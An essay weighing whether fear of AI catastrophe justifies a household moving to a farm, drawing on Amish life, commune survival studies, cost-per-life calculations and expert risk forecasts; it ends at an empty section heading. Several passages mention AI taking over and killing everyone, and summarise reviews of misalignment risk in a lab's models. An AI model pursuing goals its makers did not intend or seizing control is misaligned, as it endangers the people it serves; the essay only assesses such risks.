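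The Amish mostly judge a device by what it would do to their community. Cars would let members live far apart, so the Amish may not own them, but most may hire a driver. Many districts allow a telephone in a shed outside but not in the house. The Amish refuse grid power because it would connect the home to the outside world. They often accept other sources of power. Valentini's *The Amish Way* describes diesel engines, compressed-air appliances, and solar panels that pump water and charge the batteries for buggy lights.

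These rules would help in a fuel shortage, because they keep horses in use and families within buggy distance of each other. But the Amish did not design them for a collapse, and a diesel-powered furniture workshop would stop when the fuel ran out.

### What the Amish buy and sell

About 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. The population doubles about every 20 years. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults. Over the past year the Amish founded 43 new settlements, and no existing settlement dissolved.

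Most Amish people no longer farm for a living, the historian Steven Nolt told McDowell News in *Beyond the Barn*. Most still do in a few small settlements, but not in the large ones in Pennsylvania and Ohio. According to Elizabethtown College, fewer than 10 percent of households in some communities get their main income from farming. Many men work in construction or make furniture, sheds and gazebos, and many families farm as a hobby. Greksa (2002) describes the same move from small, self-sufficient farms to wage labour in the settlement around Geauga, Ohio.

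The Amish therefore need customers with money to spend on gazebos. They also buy steel, glass, cloth, fuel and medicines, and they use modern hospitals. Their way of life also depends on legal exemptions. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from military service, social security and schooling up to the age of 16. A government fighting for its survival might withdraw all three.

### How long they live

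*Living the Good Life?* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2012) compared the lifespans of Amish people in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, with those of white participants in a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts. Everyone was born between 1887 and 1921 and had lived to at least 30. Amish men lived about three years longer than the Framingham men, and the women in both groups lived about equally long.

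Amish people also went to hospital much less. In the early 2000s, hospitals discharged about 37 of every 10,000 Amish men a year after treatment for heart and circulatory disease, compared with 273 of every 10,000 white American men. The Amish population is younger, but the Amish still had far fewer stays after adjusting for age. They may have been healthier, or may have gone without treatment that would have helped.

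Mitchell and colleagues suggest that less smoking, more exercise and close community life may explain the men's longer lives. Their sampling method may also have exaggerated the advantage. They started with Amish people who had joined recent health studies, then traced those people's ancestors and the ancestors' siblings. A man who died at 31 without children could enter the sample only as an ancestor's sibling. The comparison also starts at age 30, so it leaves out the deaths of children and of most young mothers.

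Close community life may have helped the Amish in ordinary years, but it was dangerous during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ali, Kondapally and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Outbreak in an Amish Community*, describe an outbreak in Ohio in May 2020 that spread through social gatherings. After the first seven cases, 23 of 30 other residents who were tested were positive.

Stein, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Closed but Not Protected*, counted obituaries in *The Budget*, a newspaper for Amish and conservative Mennonite readers. In November 2020, during the autumn wedding season, they found 76 deaths, compared with an average of about 34 in the same month of the previous five years. Stein, Colyer and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways to Immunity*, added 2021 and compared the results with the whole United States. Adding up their monthly figures gives these totals:

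| Deaths above the 2015–19 average | Amish and Mennonite obituaries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 48% | 21% |
| 2021 | 22% | 24% |

Stein and colleagues emphasise that American deaths fell for a few months in 2021, after vaccines arrived, while Amish and Mennonite deaths did not. That is true of some months, but the yearly totals show that the Amish and Mennonites did much worse than everyone else in 2020 and about the same in 2021. Many of their most vulnerable members had probably died by then, and others had gained some immunity from infection. The paper uses fewer than 600 obituaries a year, more than half of them from Ohio in 2020 and earlier, so small differences mean little.

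Amish people kept meeting in each other's homes, so living in the country without cars did not make them safer from infection. A congregation could isolate itself well if it agreed to stop meeting, but its members would have to give up worship and mutual help just when they most wanted them.

### If the surrounding economy stopped

Amish communities would start with advantages that almost nobody else in North America has. Many members can handle horses, mend harness, preserve food and heat a house with wood. They are used to helping each other after a fire or an illness. Even where few households farm, those few could teach the rest, and young carpenters who grew up on farms would learn faster than programmers. Neighbouring farmers with no diesel might offer them land in return for help with ploughing.

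Whether the Amish could feed themselves immediately is less clear. A typical congregation has about 30 households and 240 people. If three of the households farm 80 acres each and the other 27 have five acres each, they have 375 acres in total. At the yields a household might expect without industrial inputs, 240 people need about 276 acres for wheat and fallow, which leaves only 99 acres to feed all the horses and cows, grow vegetables and supply firewood. A settlement where most families still farm would have plenty of land to spare.

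Hungry outsiders could be a worse problem. Lancaster County is only about 100 km from Philadelphia, and the Amish refuse to use violence, even in self-defence. Mennonites in southern Ukraine, prosperous farmers who also rejected violence, faced this danger when the Russian state broke down after 1917. Armed bands robbed their villages and killed hundreds of them. Some young men took up arms despite their church's teaching. Typhus and famine followed, and American Mennonites sent food. About 20,000 survivors moved to Canada in the 1920s.

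Skill and solidarity helped many of these Mennonites recover, but so did food from abroad and a country willing to take them in. If the whole modern economy stopped, the Amish would probably do better than most Americans, especially in small settlements far from cities. Many Amish could still die in the first few years.

### Why religious communes lasted longer

Someone who cannot accept Amish beliefs might start a community with like-minded people. Most such attempts in nineteenth-century America failed quickly. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Only 17 percent of the secular ones lasted ten years, compared with 63 percent of the religious ones. If the risk of closing stayed constant, about 16 percent of secular communes and 5 percent of religious communes closed each year.

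In 2000 the anthropologist Richard Sosis examined 200 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious ones were more likely than secular ones to survive at every stage. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, looked for the reason in the rules of 83 communes. Some made members give up alcohol, meat, private property or sex. Such rules may discourage people who want to eat without doing their share of the work, and accepting them shows other members that a person is committed.

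Religious communes with more of these demands lasted longer, but secular communes gained no clear benefit from them. Sosis argues that believers treat a rule as sacred, while secular members keep asking whether it is worth the trouble. Another possible explanation is that communes that lasted for decades had more time to make rules and left historians more records of them. Demanding rules can also have disadvantages. The Shakers have lasted for more than two centuries, but they banned sex and now have only a handful of members.

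Religious communities may also survive disappointment better. Their members expect the main reward after death, so a bad harvest doesn't prove that the project has failed. People who form a commune because they fear AI expect their reward when the catastrophe comes, so each year without one gives them another reason to go back to their old jobs.

Bader and colleagues followed modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. Of the 454 whose fate they could establish, 19 percent closed. If the 96 they could not trace had also closed, the figure would be 33 percent. The surviving communes had an average of 21 members, compared with 10 for those that closed.

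After allowing for size, age, land ownership and other differences, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of religion. They estimated that religious communes had about 48 percent better odds of survival, but with only 233 communes in that analysis, the difference could reflect either chance or a real effect. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving. The researchers also write that each 1 percent increase in membership made survival 60 percent likelier, but they misread their own equation, which implies that doubling the membership raised the odds by about 39 percent.

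### What happened to the communes of the 1960s

Most of the well-known rural communes that young Americans founded in the 1960s and 1970s closed or changed greatly, but nobody kept a full count, so there is no reliable survival rate. Artists started Drop City in Colorado in 1965 and welcomed anyone who turned up. Publicity brought crowds of visitors, the founders left, and by the early 1970s the site was empty.

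The Farm, in Tennessee, was much better organised. About 300 people followed the teacher Stephen Gaskin there from San Francisco in 1971, and the community grew to more than 1,000. Members shared their money and grew much of their food, but ran up large debts. In 1983 they stopped pooling their income and began charging each adult dues. Most of the residents left. The community still has a few hundred residents, who earn their own livings.

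Personal relationships mattered as well as money. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, quoted by Bader and colleagues, found that the best predictor of leaving a commune was how little love a person received from the other members. Later communes gave similar reasons for closing. One in California closed after the landowner sold the site, one in Colorado blamed poor leadership and having no procedure for settling conflicts, and a third lost key members to family duties.

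The Twin Oaks commune, founded in Virginia in 1967, has lasted more than half a century without a shared religion. Its members must work a set number of hours each week but can choose among many jobs, and the community sells goods to outsiders. Twin Oaks shows that a secular group can last, but it has always had customers, roads and hospitals nearby.

### Living alone, or with hired guards

A family living alone avoids these quarrels but has nobody to rescue it. In 1936 Karp Lykov, a member of a persecuted Russian religious group, took his wife and two children into the Siberian forest. They had two more children and met almost nobody until geologists found them in 1978.

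The Lykovs show that a family can survive alone for decades, but may suffer badly. Their kettles rusted through, and they could not replace them. In June 1961 snow killed the crops in their garden, and the mother, Akulina, starved to death. A single rye plant came up the next year. The family guarded it day and night from mice and squirrels, and used its 18 grains to start their crop again. None of the four children married. Three died within a few months in 1981, and the surviving daughter later relied on visitors for supplies.

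Wealthy people can hire staff, but their authority may end when money loses its value. In *Survival of the Richest* (2022), the American writer Douglas Rushkoff describes a group of rich men who asked how to keep control of their guards after a collapse. Their ideas included locking up the food with combinations only they knew, and making the guards wear some kind of disciplinary collar. Armed guards could force an owner to reveal a combination.

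A guard would have much more reason to stay loyal if the retreat sheltered the guard's family. Ten guards with families of four would eat about ten tonnes of wheat a year, so the owner would need something closer to a village than a bunker. Before the disaster began, the guards would have to know each other, trust the owner and expect a fair share of the food. Robot guards would need no food, but an owner who feared AI would have to trust armed machines.

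### Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects groups like the Amish to outlast the present civilisation. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that falling birth rates will soon shrink the world's population. A smaller population will invent less and do less of the large-scale production that makes modern goods cheap, so groups that use little technology will lose less by refusing it. If these groups keep having many children and stay separate enough to keep them in the community, they will eventually replace everyone else, much as Christians outgrew the rest of the Roman Empire.

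The forecast's arithmetic is sound if the growth continues. At one doubling every 20 years, today's Amish population would reach 13.5 million in a century and 300 million in about 190 years. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would together make up only 1 to 1.5 percent of humanity after a century, but this is a weak objection because the forecast covers several centuries.

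Another reader doubted that 300 million Amish people could live in small rural communities in the United States. At 11 acres for each family of four, they would need about 825 million acres, nearly all the land now in American farms. They could move into towns, but their children would meet more outsiders and might be more likely to leave or have smaller families. Many Amish have already left farming, and most of their children have stayed Amish, which suggests that they can adapt to some extent. But their workshops depend on a richer society for customers.

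Amish population growth also depends heavily on how many children couples have and how many of those children stay. If couples have five children and 85 percent stay, each couple leaves about 4.25 Amish adults. If they have three and 60 percent stay, each couple leaves 1.8, and the population shrinks. Jabberwocking's *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes high fertility in such groups to keeping women at home with little education. That explanation is too simple, because poorly educated women in many countries now have small families. Still, many newcomers would refuse to accept those limits on women.

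Hanson makes an exception if people develop full AGI or end ageing first. This exception matters a lot to anyone who fears AI, because machines that can invent things would keep technology advancing even as the population fell. And if AI killed everyone, the Amish would die too. Even if Hanson is right, a group's survival over centuries is little comfort to any one member. For example, the Amish population kept growing through 2020, even though its death rate rose sharply that year.

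### What a newcomer can copy

A group of friends can copy several Amish habits without sharing the faith. They can live close enough to walk to each other's houses, help with each other's harvests and pay into a common fund for medical bills. They can try a new machine for a year before deciding whether it does more good than harm. The record of communes suggests that the group should also own its land, choose members carefully and agree in writing how to settle disputes and what happens to a family's money if the family leaves.

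The reasons Amish people keep doing these things are much harder to copy. They learn farm and household work from childhood, speak their own German dialect and expect to spend their lives among the same people. They promise at baptism to obey the church, and someone who breaks that promise may lose the company of nearly everyone they know. A contract between former colleagues cannot create that kind of loyalty. Outsiders can join the Amish, but few do, and someone who joined only to survive a catastrophe would have to profess beliefs they did not hold.

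A newcomer could instead buy a house a few miles from an Amish settlement. Farriers, harness makers and people who plough with horses would live nearby, and the newcomer might befriend them through years of trade and help. Land there can be expensive because young Amish couples want it too. In a long shortage, the congregation would probably feed its own members first.

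## Weighing the move against cheaper preparation

A household can prepare for a catastrophe without moving to a farm. It can store food and water, buy good masks, and arrange to stay with relatives in the country if the city becomes dangerous. A household considering the move should therefore compare it with the best cheaper plan, not with doing nothing.

The decision rule is:

**Value of moving = sum over catastrophes of (probability × gain in survival) − added risk of death in ordinary years − other losses in ordinary years**

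The gain in survival from moving is the improvement over the next best plan. Moving also brings losses, including income, schooling and friends. To weigh these losses against the gain, the household has to decide how much it would pay for a slightly lower risk of death.

### A ten-year example

Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 5 percent chance that AI takes over and kills everyone, and a 3 percent chance of a partial catastrophe, such as a very long blackout or an engineered pandemic. The farm makes no difference in the first case, but suppose it helps in the second as follows.

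| Plan | Chance of surviving a partial catastrophe | Gain over no preparation, across the decade |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 60% | None |
| Supplies and a place to go | 70% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Established farm | 80% | 0.6 percentage points |

The farm's gain over no preparation is 3 percent of 20 points, or 0.6 points, but its gain over the cheap plan is only 0.3 points. Comparing the farm with doing nothing credits it with benefits that a stocked cellar would also have brought.

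Now suppose that living and working on the farm adds 0.03 points a year to each person's risk of dying in an ordinary year. Over ten years that comes to 0.3 points, which roughly cancels the gain. The farm breaks even when

**chance of partial catastrophe = added ordinary risk ÷ gain in survival = 0.3 ÷ 10 = 3 percent**

The result is sensitive to most of the inputs.

| Change to the example | Net gain from the farm over ten years | Break-even chance of partial catastrophe |
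|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 3% |
| Partial catastrophe has a 1% chance | −0.2 points | 3% |
| Partial catastrophe has a 10% chance | +0.7 points | 3% |
| The farm raises survival to 90% | +0.3 points | 1.5% |
| The farm is no better than supplies for the first five years | −0.15 points | 6% |
| Ordinary risk rises by 0.06 points a year | −0.3 points | 6% |
| Ordinary risk does not rise | +0.3 points | 0% |

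The fifth row is probably closer to real life than the first, because a beginner needs years to become a reliable farmer.

### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

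| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the risk is spread evenly between those dates, the chance by the end of 2036 is about 2.2 percent with rapid progress and 0.4 percent with slow progress. If progress is rapid, the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent by 2100. That is 5 points higher than their estimate for AI alone, which suggests that other dangers add about 0.7 percent per decade. With rapid progress, the total for the next ten years is just under 3 percent, but this includes catastrophes that leave no survivors.

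So the example's 3 percent slightly overstates the case for the farm, even in a world of rapid progress. Its survival rates also overstate it. A disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity would count in the survey, but most unprepared people would live through it, so a farm could save far fewer people than the example assumes. On the other hand, a year-long blackout in one country could be terrible for families there but would not count in the survey unless it killed a tenth of humanity.

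Informed people give very different estimates of the risk. In the same institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12 percent. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, put it at about 2 percent. Some insiders are much more worried than either group. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

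Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such a number and that it sounds more scientific than it is. The criticism is fair, but a household still has to decide, and it can do so without a precise probability if it can judge whether the chance of a partial catastrophe is clearly above or below its break-even point. Hubinger's figure helps little with that judgment because it is an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

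*Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* argues that AGI is more likely to bring war, unrest or a breakdown of supplies than an attempt to kill everyone. Somebody who agrees might keep the 5 percent estimate for extinction but put 10 percent on a partial catastrophe, and the farm would then offer a much better chance of survival.

Today's models are less dangerous than those long-range forecasts might suggest. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much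 less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. If limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since July. More of the decade's risk therefore probably falls in its later years. That would give a new farmer more time to learn, but by then an AI might have less need to keep people alive.

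### Floods, civil wars and failed prophecies

Another way to estimate the risk is to count how often societies have broken down before, as B. J. Campbell's *The Surprisingly Solid Mathematical Case of the Tin Foil Hat Gun Prepper* (2018) does for the United States. Campbell, a stormwater hydrologist, calculates the risk of political violence the way he would calculate the risk of a flood. A house with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has about a 26 percent chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

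He counts two nationwide violent revolts, the War of Independence and the Civil War, in about 340 years of settlement. That is 0.59 percent a year. Over a 79-year life, the chance of at least one is

**1 − (1 − 2/340)⁷⁹ ≈ 37 percent**

Over ten years it is 5.7 percent, almost twice the example's chance of a partial catastrophe.

The arithmetic is correct, but two events are very little evidence. They are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.07 to 2.1 percent a year, or a ten-year chance of 0.7 to 19 percent. Conditions have also changed greatly since 1861. Most importantly for this decision, the Civil War killed only about 2 percent of the population. Even a farm that protected its owners perfectly would have raised their chance of survival by only about 2 points, and armies crossed a lot of farmland and took food from it. If the ten-year chance of war is Campbell's 5.7 percent,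 such a farm would raise a household's chance of surviving the decade by about 0.11 points. Campbell's estimate is therefore a poor argument for moving, though a decent one for keeping supplies.

Campbell's method at least starts from actual events. Theory-based forecasts of collapse have a bad record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but farmers raised their yields and nothing close to that happened. Gary North, an American writer who expected the Y2K bug to bring down banks and power grids, moved to rural Arkansas before 2000. In the mid-2000s, several authors predicted that scarce oil would soon make suburban life impossible, but American oil production then more than doubled.

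In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), John-Clark Levin replied to a reader who was sceptical of doomsday predictions in general because people have always made them, with very little success. Levin answered that the same scepticism would have led people to dismiss the danger of nuclear war, even though calculations of what warheads can do gave them good reason to take it seriously.

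Levin is right that past failures can't settle the matter, because nobody would be around to record that a forecast of extinction came true. A modest forecast can also be reasonable even if the event never happens. If ten unrelated dangers each had a 10 percent chance of striking, there would be a 35 percent chance that none did. But Ehrlich and North were far more confident than that, and a family that followed North to Arkansas would have spent 27 years there by now. Their record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date, and to avoid plans that help only if the date is right.

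### Dying in an ordinary year

Rural Americans die younger than urban Americans. The National Center for Health Statistics found that in 2019 the age-adjusted death rate was 834 per 100,000 people in rural areas and 693 in urban areas. The rural rate was 20 percent higher, up from 7 percent higher in 1999. A 40-year-old American has about a 0.2 percent chance of dying in a given year, so a 20 percent increase would add 0.04 percentage points.

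A family that moves would not necessarily take on this whole difference. Rural Americans are poorer on average, smoke more and are less likely to have good health insurance, but a newcomer need not share these traits. Young, healthy people also leave for the cities, while some of those who stay are too ill to move. In England, people in rural areas live about two years longer than people in urban areas, probably because much of the English countryside is rich.

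But some of the danger does come from living in the country and farming. American farming, forestry and fishing together have about 20 workplace deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.5 across all jobs and fewer still in offices. An office worker who took up full-time farming would add nearly 0.02 percentage points to their yearly risk of dying at work. About 40 percent of American road deaths happen in rural areas, where only a fifth of the population lives. In 2013 Sage Myers and colleagues found that the risk of dying from an injury was about 22 percent higher in the most rural counties than in the most urban ones. Cities had more murders, but the additional accidental deaths in the country outweighed them.

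For an adult who farms full-time, 0.03 points a year is therefore a reasonable guess. It is probably too high for a village desk worker who grows vegetables at weekends. It could be far too low for someone with a bad heart, because more than 100 rural American hospitals have closed or stopped admitting patients since 2010, and a long drive can be fatal after a stroke.

### The price of the last ten points

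Suppose a family of four gives up $30,000 a year by moving, after allowing for cheaper housing and home-grown food. Over ten years that is $300,000. The next table splits the cheap plan into two steps, assuming the first raises the family's chance of surviving a partial catastrophe from 60 to 63 percent.

| Step | Extra cost over ten years | Survival in a partial catastrophe | Cost per expected life saved |
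|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' supplies, masks and better passwords | $800 | From 60% to 63% | About $220,000 |
| Six months' food, stored water and a place to go | $4,200 | From 63% to 70% | $500,000 |
| Established farm | $295,000 | From 70% to 80% | About $25 million |

The last figure comes from multiplying the 3 percent chance of a partial catastrophe by the 10-point gain and by four people, which gives 0.012 lives. Dividing $295,000 by 0.012 gives about $25 million per life. This figure leaves out the deaths that the farm itself causes.

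The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13 million when deciding whether to build a safer road. By that standard, both cheap steps are well worth their cost, but the farm is too expensive. If the farm also adds 0.03 percentage points of ordinary risk a year, the chance of a partial catastrophe over the decade would have to be almost 9 percent to justify the move. That is about three times the chance implied by the median expert's answers for all catastrophes combined, even with rapid AI progress.

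Some losses from moving are hard to price. A teenager may have only one school within reach, and it may not teach physics or have other students who share their interests. One parent may be able to work remotely while the other gives up a career. Grandparents may see the children twice a year instead of every Sunday. Existing relationships are also a form of preparation, since old friends are more likely than new neighbours to take a family in.

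Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks disaster is probable and near, partly because a normal future may still happen. He adds that living as if there were no normal tomorrow can be fun for a day or perhaps a month, but not for years.

Levin goes further and tells readers to take a holiday in Italy now, because if AGI goes well they will be rich enough later that their savings will matter little, and if it goes badly they may be dead. The same reasoning counts against moving to a farm they would not enjoy. The more likely someone thinks it is that everyone will die within ten years, the more precious those years are, and the less sense it makes to spend them farming out of fear.

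He also advises against motorcycles. He expects AI to bring medicine that lets people live much longer, so a 35-year-old who dies in a crash could lose far more than the 45 years they might expect today. The same applies to fatal accidents with tractors and quad bikes. People who die in a catastrophe would lose those extra years too, so the break-even point doesn't change much, but the potential loss is a reason to take the ordinary risks of a farm seriously.

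### What people who expect AGI soon recommend

Levin puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at more than half, but none of his eleven recommendations is to move to the country. The closest are copying irreplaceable files to offline drives and getting to know more people well. He thinks jobs that depend on human relationships will be the last to disappear.

Ben Norman's *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the most specific advice on household supplies. Norman thinks personal preparation is pointless if everyone dies, unnecessary if life goes on much as before, and useful in what he calls the "messy middle", which includes a pandemic far worse than COVID-19 or a cyberattack on essential services. He suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on it, then going back to helping prevent the disaster.

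His first measure is a reusable respirator with filters, which costs roughly £20 to £40. It has to fit, so family members may need different sizes, and men with beards should shave them off. The second is better computer security, with a different password for every account, backups, and a family agreement to check any urgent request for money through another channel before sending it. The third is enough food, water and medicine for one or two weeks. He says people with plenty of space and money might reasonably store one or two months' worth, but that the benefit of more is less clear.

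A writer who works on biosecurity makes a similar case in *I'm pretty worried*. Several of the large projects that experts want governments to carry out against engineered diseases have a household version. Because people care much more about their own survival than about strangers', the writer thinks the household versions are worth buying for purely selfish reasons.

The forecasts support preparing for small disasters first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened, they thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035. The most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Two weeks of food and a backup of the family's documents would help with many such events.

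Norman's package includes only two weeks of food, so it is a poor substitute for a farm in a year-long blackout, which is when a farm is most useful. A household worried about such a blackout would do well to buy the second step in the table too. Six months of food for four people is about 450 kg of rice or its equivalent, which fits in a large cupboard and costs less than one month of the farm family's lost income.

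*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) comes closest to recommending a move to the countryside. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, advises people to secure a safe location outside cities, save a great deal of money before wages collapse, get citizenship in a country likely to share in AI's profits, and build a supportive community. He chose steps that would also be useful if AGI came late. The safe location could be a cousin's spare room outside the city, and someone who needs to save as much as possible should usually keep their city job.

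Todd wants people to build up savings because their labour may lose its value. Levin supports an emergency fund, but thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually benefit more from spending a dollar now than after 2050. Who is right depends on whether goods become cheap before wages disappear. Buying a farm does badly on both views, since it uses up savings and leaves less room for holidays.

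### Too early or too late

A farm protects a family only if they move there several years before the catastrophe. Some people close to the technology think there may be much less time. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, told the BBC that it might take two years in the worst case. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that he also described a scenario lasting six months to a year, and that he knew of colleagues who had looked at rural property.

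If Coxon's short timescales are right, a family that moves now would have one or two poor harvests before the disaster and would live mostly on bought food, just like a family in town with plenty of stockpiled food. If the danger is 15 years away, the family can wait five years and still have ten years to learn. Moving now has the clearest advantage over waiting if the catastrophe comes in about five to ten years.

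Waiting works well only if a warning comes early enough, and the signs may be hard to read. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If specialists with access to the company's private data can't be sure whether that threshold has been crossed, a family relying on the news is unlikely to know either.

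But the family can shorten the time it would need by renting an allotment, learning first aid, and spending a couple of summers helping on a farm. These steps cost little, and the family would find out whether it likes the work. If they cut the learning period from five years to three, the family would still have time to prepare after a later warning.

Moving back to the city is expensive. Selling a $250,000 smallholding might cost $15,000 in fees, and city rents may have risen in the meantime. A programmer who has been away for five years would struggle to get the old job back, if it still existed. Renting a farmhouse for a year before selling the flat would avoid the worst of these problems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends writing a plan now but calls it a terrible idea to change everything because of an uncertain prediction. A useful plan would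 specify where the family will go, what they will bring, and what event will make them leave. That event should be an early one, because hungry people in Dutch cities who waited too long in 1944 found guards on the bridges.

### Who should still move

Moving is easier to justify for a household that loses little by it. If both parents can keep their jobs online and the family gives up only $5,000 a year, the break-even chance of a partial catastrophe falls from almost 9 percent to just under 4 percent. The case is even stronger for someone who grew up on a farm and stands to inherit it, because the land costs nothing extra and the farm would be productive from the start.

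The gain also depends on where the household lives now. A family on the twentieth floor next to a naval base, with no room for supplies and no relatives elsewhere, might gain much more than 10 points from the move. But it would get a large part of that gain by renting a house with a cellar in a small farming town, where it could still see a doctor.

Anyone who depends on dialysis or frequent hospital treatment should be very slow to move, as should anyone who would have to borrow heavily to buy the land. A parent whose partner hates the idea should probably give it up, since losing one adult to divorce leaves a two-adult farm in about as much trouble as losing one to illness.

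People who want to farm anyway have the strongest case for moving, but they still have to count the added risk of death. For a family of four, an extra 0.03 percentage points of risk per person per year comes to about $15,600 a year at $13 million per life. A family that values farm life at more than that, after subtracting its other losses, should go even if it thinks no catastrophe will happen. It should still buy the respirators and the six months of food, because its first harvests may fail and the next pandemic could reach the village.

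## Personal withdrawal and wider views on technological risk

Some people would leave the city even if they calculated that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits, because they think modern technology is bad for people or too dangerous to keep developing. They combine a decision about their own household with opinions about how everyone should live and what governments should ban.

### Three separate claims

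A person who fears AI may believe at the same time that they should move to the country, that everyone should live with less technology, and that somebody should stop the dangerous technologies. Each claim needs its own argument, because someone can consistently accept any one of them and reject the other two.

A nurse who would enjoy keeping sheep can move to Wales without wanting others to do the same. Her plan works better if most people stay where they are, because she will buy steel tools and vaccines from them, and land would cost far more if every family wanted 11 acres.

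In *The Unabomber Was Right*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that the writer Kirkpatrick Sale attacked industrial civilisation while living in a Manhattan brownstone. If Sale thought the whole of society had to change, this was not necessarily hypocritical, because moving to the woods by himself would have changed almost nothing.

Wanting to stop a dangerous technology doesn't commit anyone to a simple life either. A virologist can want a ban on experiments that make viruses more contagious and still want antibiotics and central heating. The danger would also remain if most people lived more simply. North Koreans use very little electricity, but their government has built nuclear weapons.

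Some people withdraw because they think nobody can stop the technology. In 2023 thousands of people called for a moratorium on AI development. The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth predicted in *Rage Against the Machine* that the moratorium would never come. He had already moved to Ireland, where his family could afford a small plot of land.

### Ellul on technique

Kingsnorth belongs to a tradition that includes the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Ellul wrote about "technique", which *Technique and Control* defines as the rational methods an organisation develops to reach its goals as efficiently as possible. Technique includes machines, but also office procedures, advertising and military logistics.

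Ellul writes in *The Technological Society* that before the eighteenth century, people applied technique to only a few activities. They had few tools and got better results mainly by becoming more skilful with them. New methods spread slowly because social groups were strong and closed to outsiders. Those groups later weakened. In England, landowners enclosed the common fields, and many peasants moved to factory towns where they had no village or guild to help them resist an employer.

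Ellul thought technique had since become a system that extends itself without anyone having to plan its growth. Inventors build new methods by combining old ones, so each new method gives them more to combine. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. People also deal with the problems one technique causes by adding another. Governments responded to car accidents and smog with traffic lights, driving tests and exhaust filters.

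This account explains well why a single household finds it hard to refuse new technology, but it makes the process sound more inevitable than it is. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, for example, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody is known to have produced one. Ellul's history also suggests that a family moving alone gains little independence. It would leave its old neighbours without joining a group, such as an Amish congregation, that could help it resist new technology.

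### Berry's tests for a new tool

Wendell Berry, in *Why I Am not Going To Buy A Computer*, gives individuals a way to decide. Berry, a Kentucky farmer and writer, did almost all his farm work with horses and wrote by hand in daylight. He set nine standards for a new tool in his own work:

1. It should cost less than the tool it replaces.
2. It should be at least as small in scale.
3. It should do clearly better work.
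4. It should use less energy.
5. If possible, it should run on some form of solar energy, which includes the energy of the body.
6. A person of ordinary intelligence should be able to repair it with the right tools.
7. Its owner should be able to buy and repair it as near home as possible.
8. It should come from a small, privately owned shop that will take it back for repair.
9. It should not replace or disrupt anything good that already exists, including family and community relationships.

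A solar water pump meets some of Berry's nine standards, since it works much better than a bucket and runs on sunlight. But it costs more, probably comes from another continent, and contains parts that few owners could mend. A family that insisted on all nine standards would have to carry its garden water by hand. Berry was choosing tools for a life he liked in a country with working shops and hospitals, so he had no reason to ask which tools would keep a family alive without shops or hospitals.

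Readers of *Harper's* magazine raised other problems. One pointed out that a quill pen meets the standards better than Berry's typewriter. Others noticed that Berry's wife did the typing, and one proposed "Wife" as a low-technology, energy-saving device. Berry replied that she might do the work because she liked it. The joke was unkind to her, but a household that refuses a machine needs to ask who will do the work instead, because on a farm without a pump or a washing machine it may not be the person who proposed the move.

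Three decades after his decision, Berry still had neither a computer nor a smartphone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Wendell Berry is still not going to buy a computer*.

### Kingsnorth's degrees of refusal

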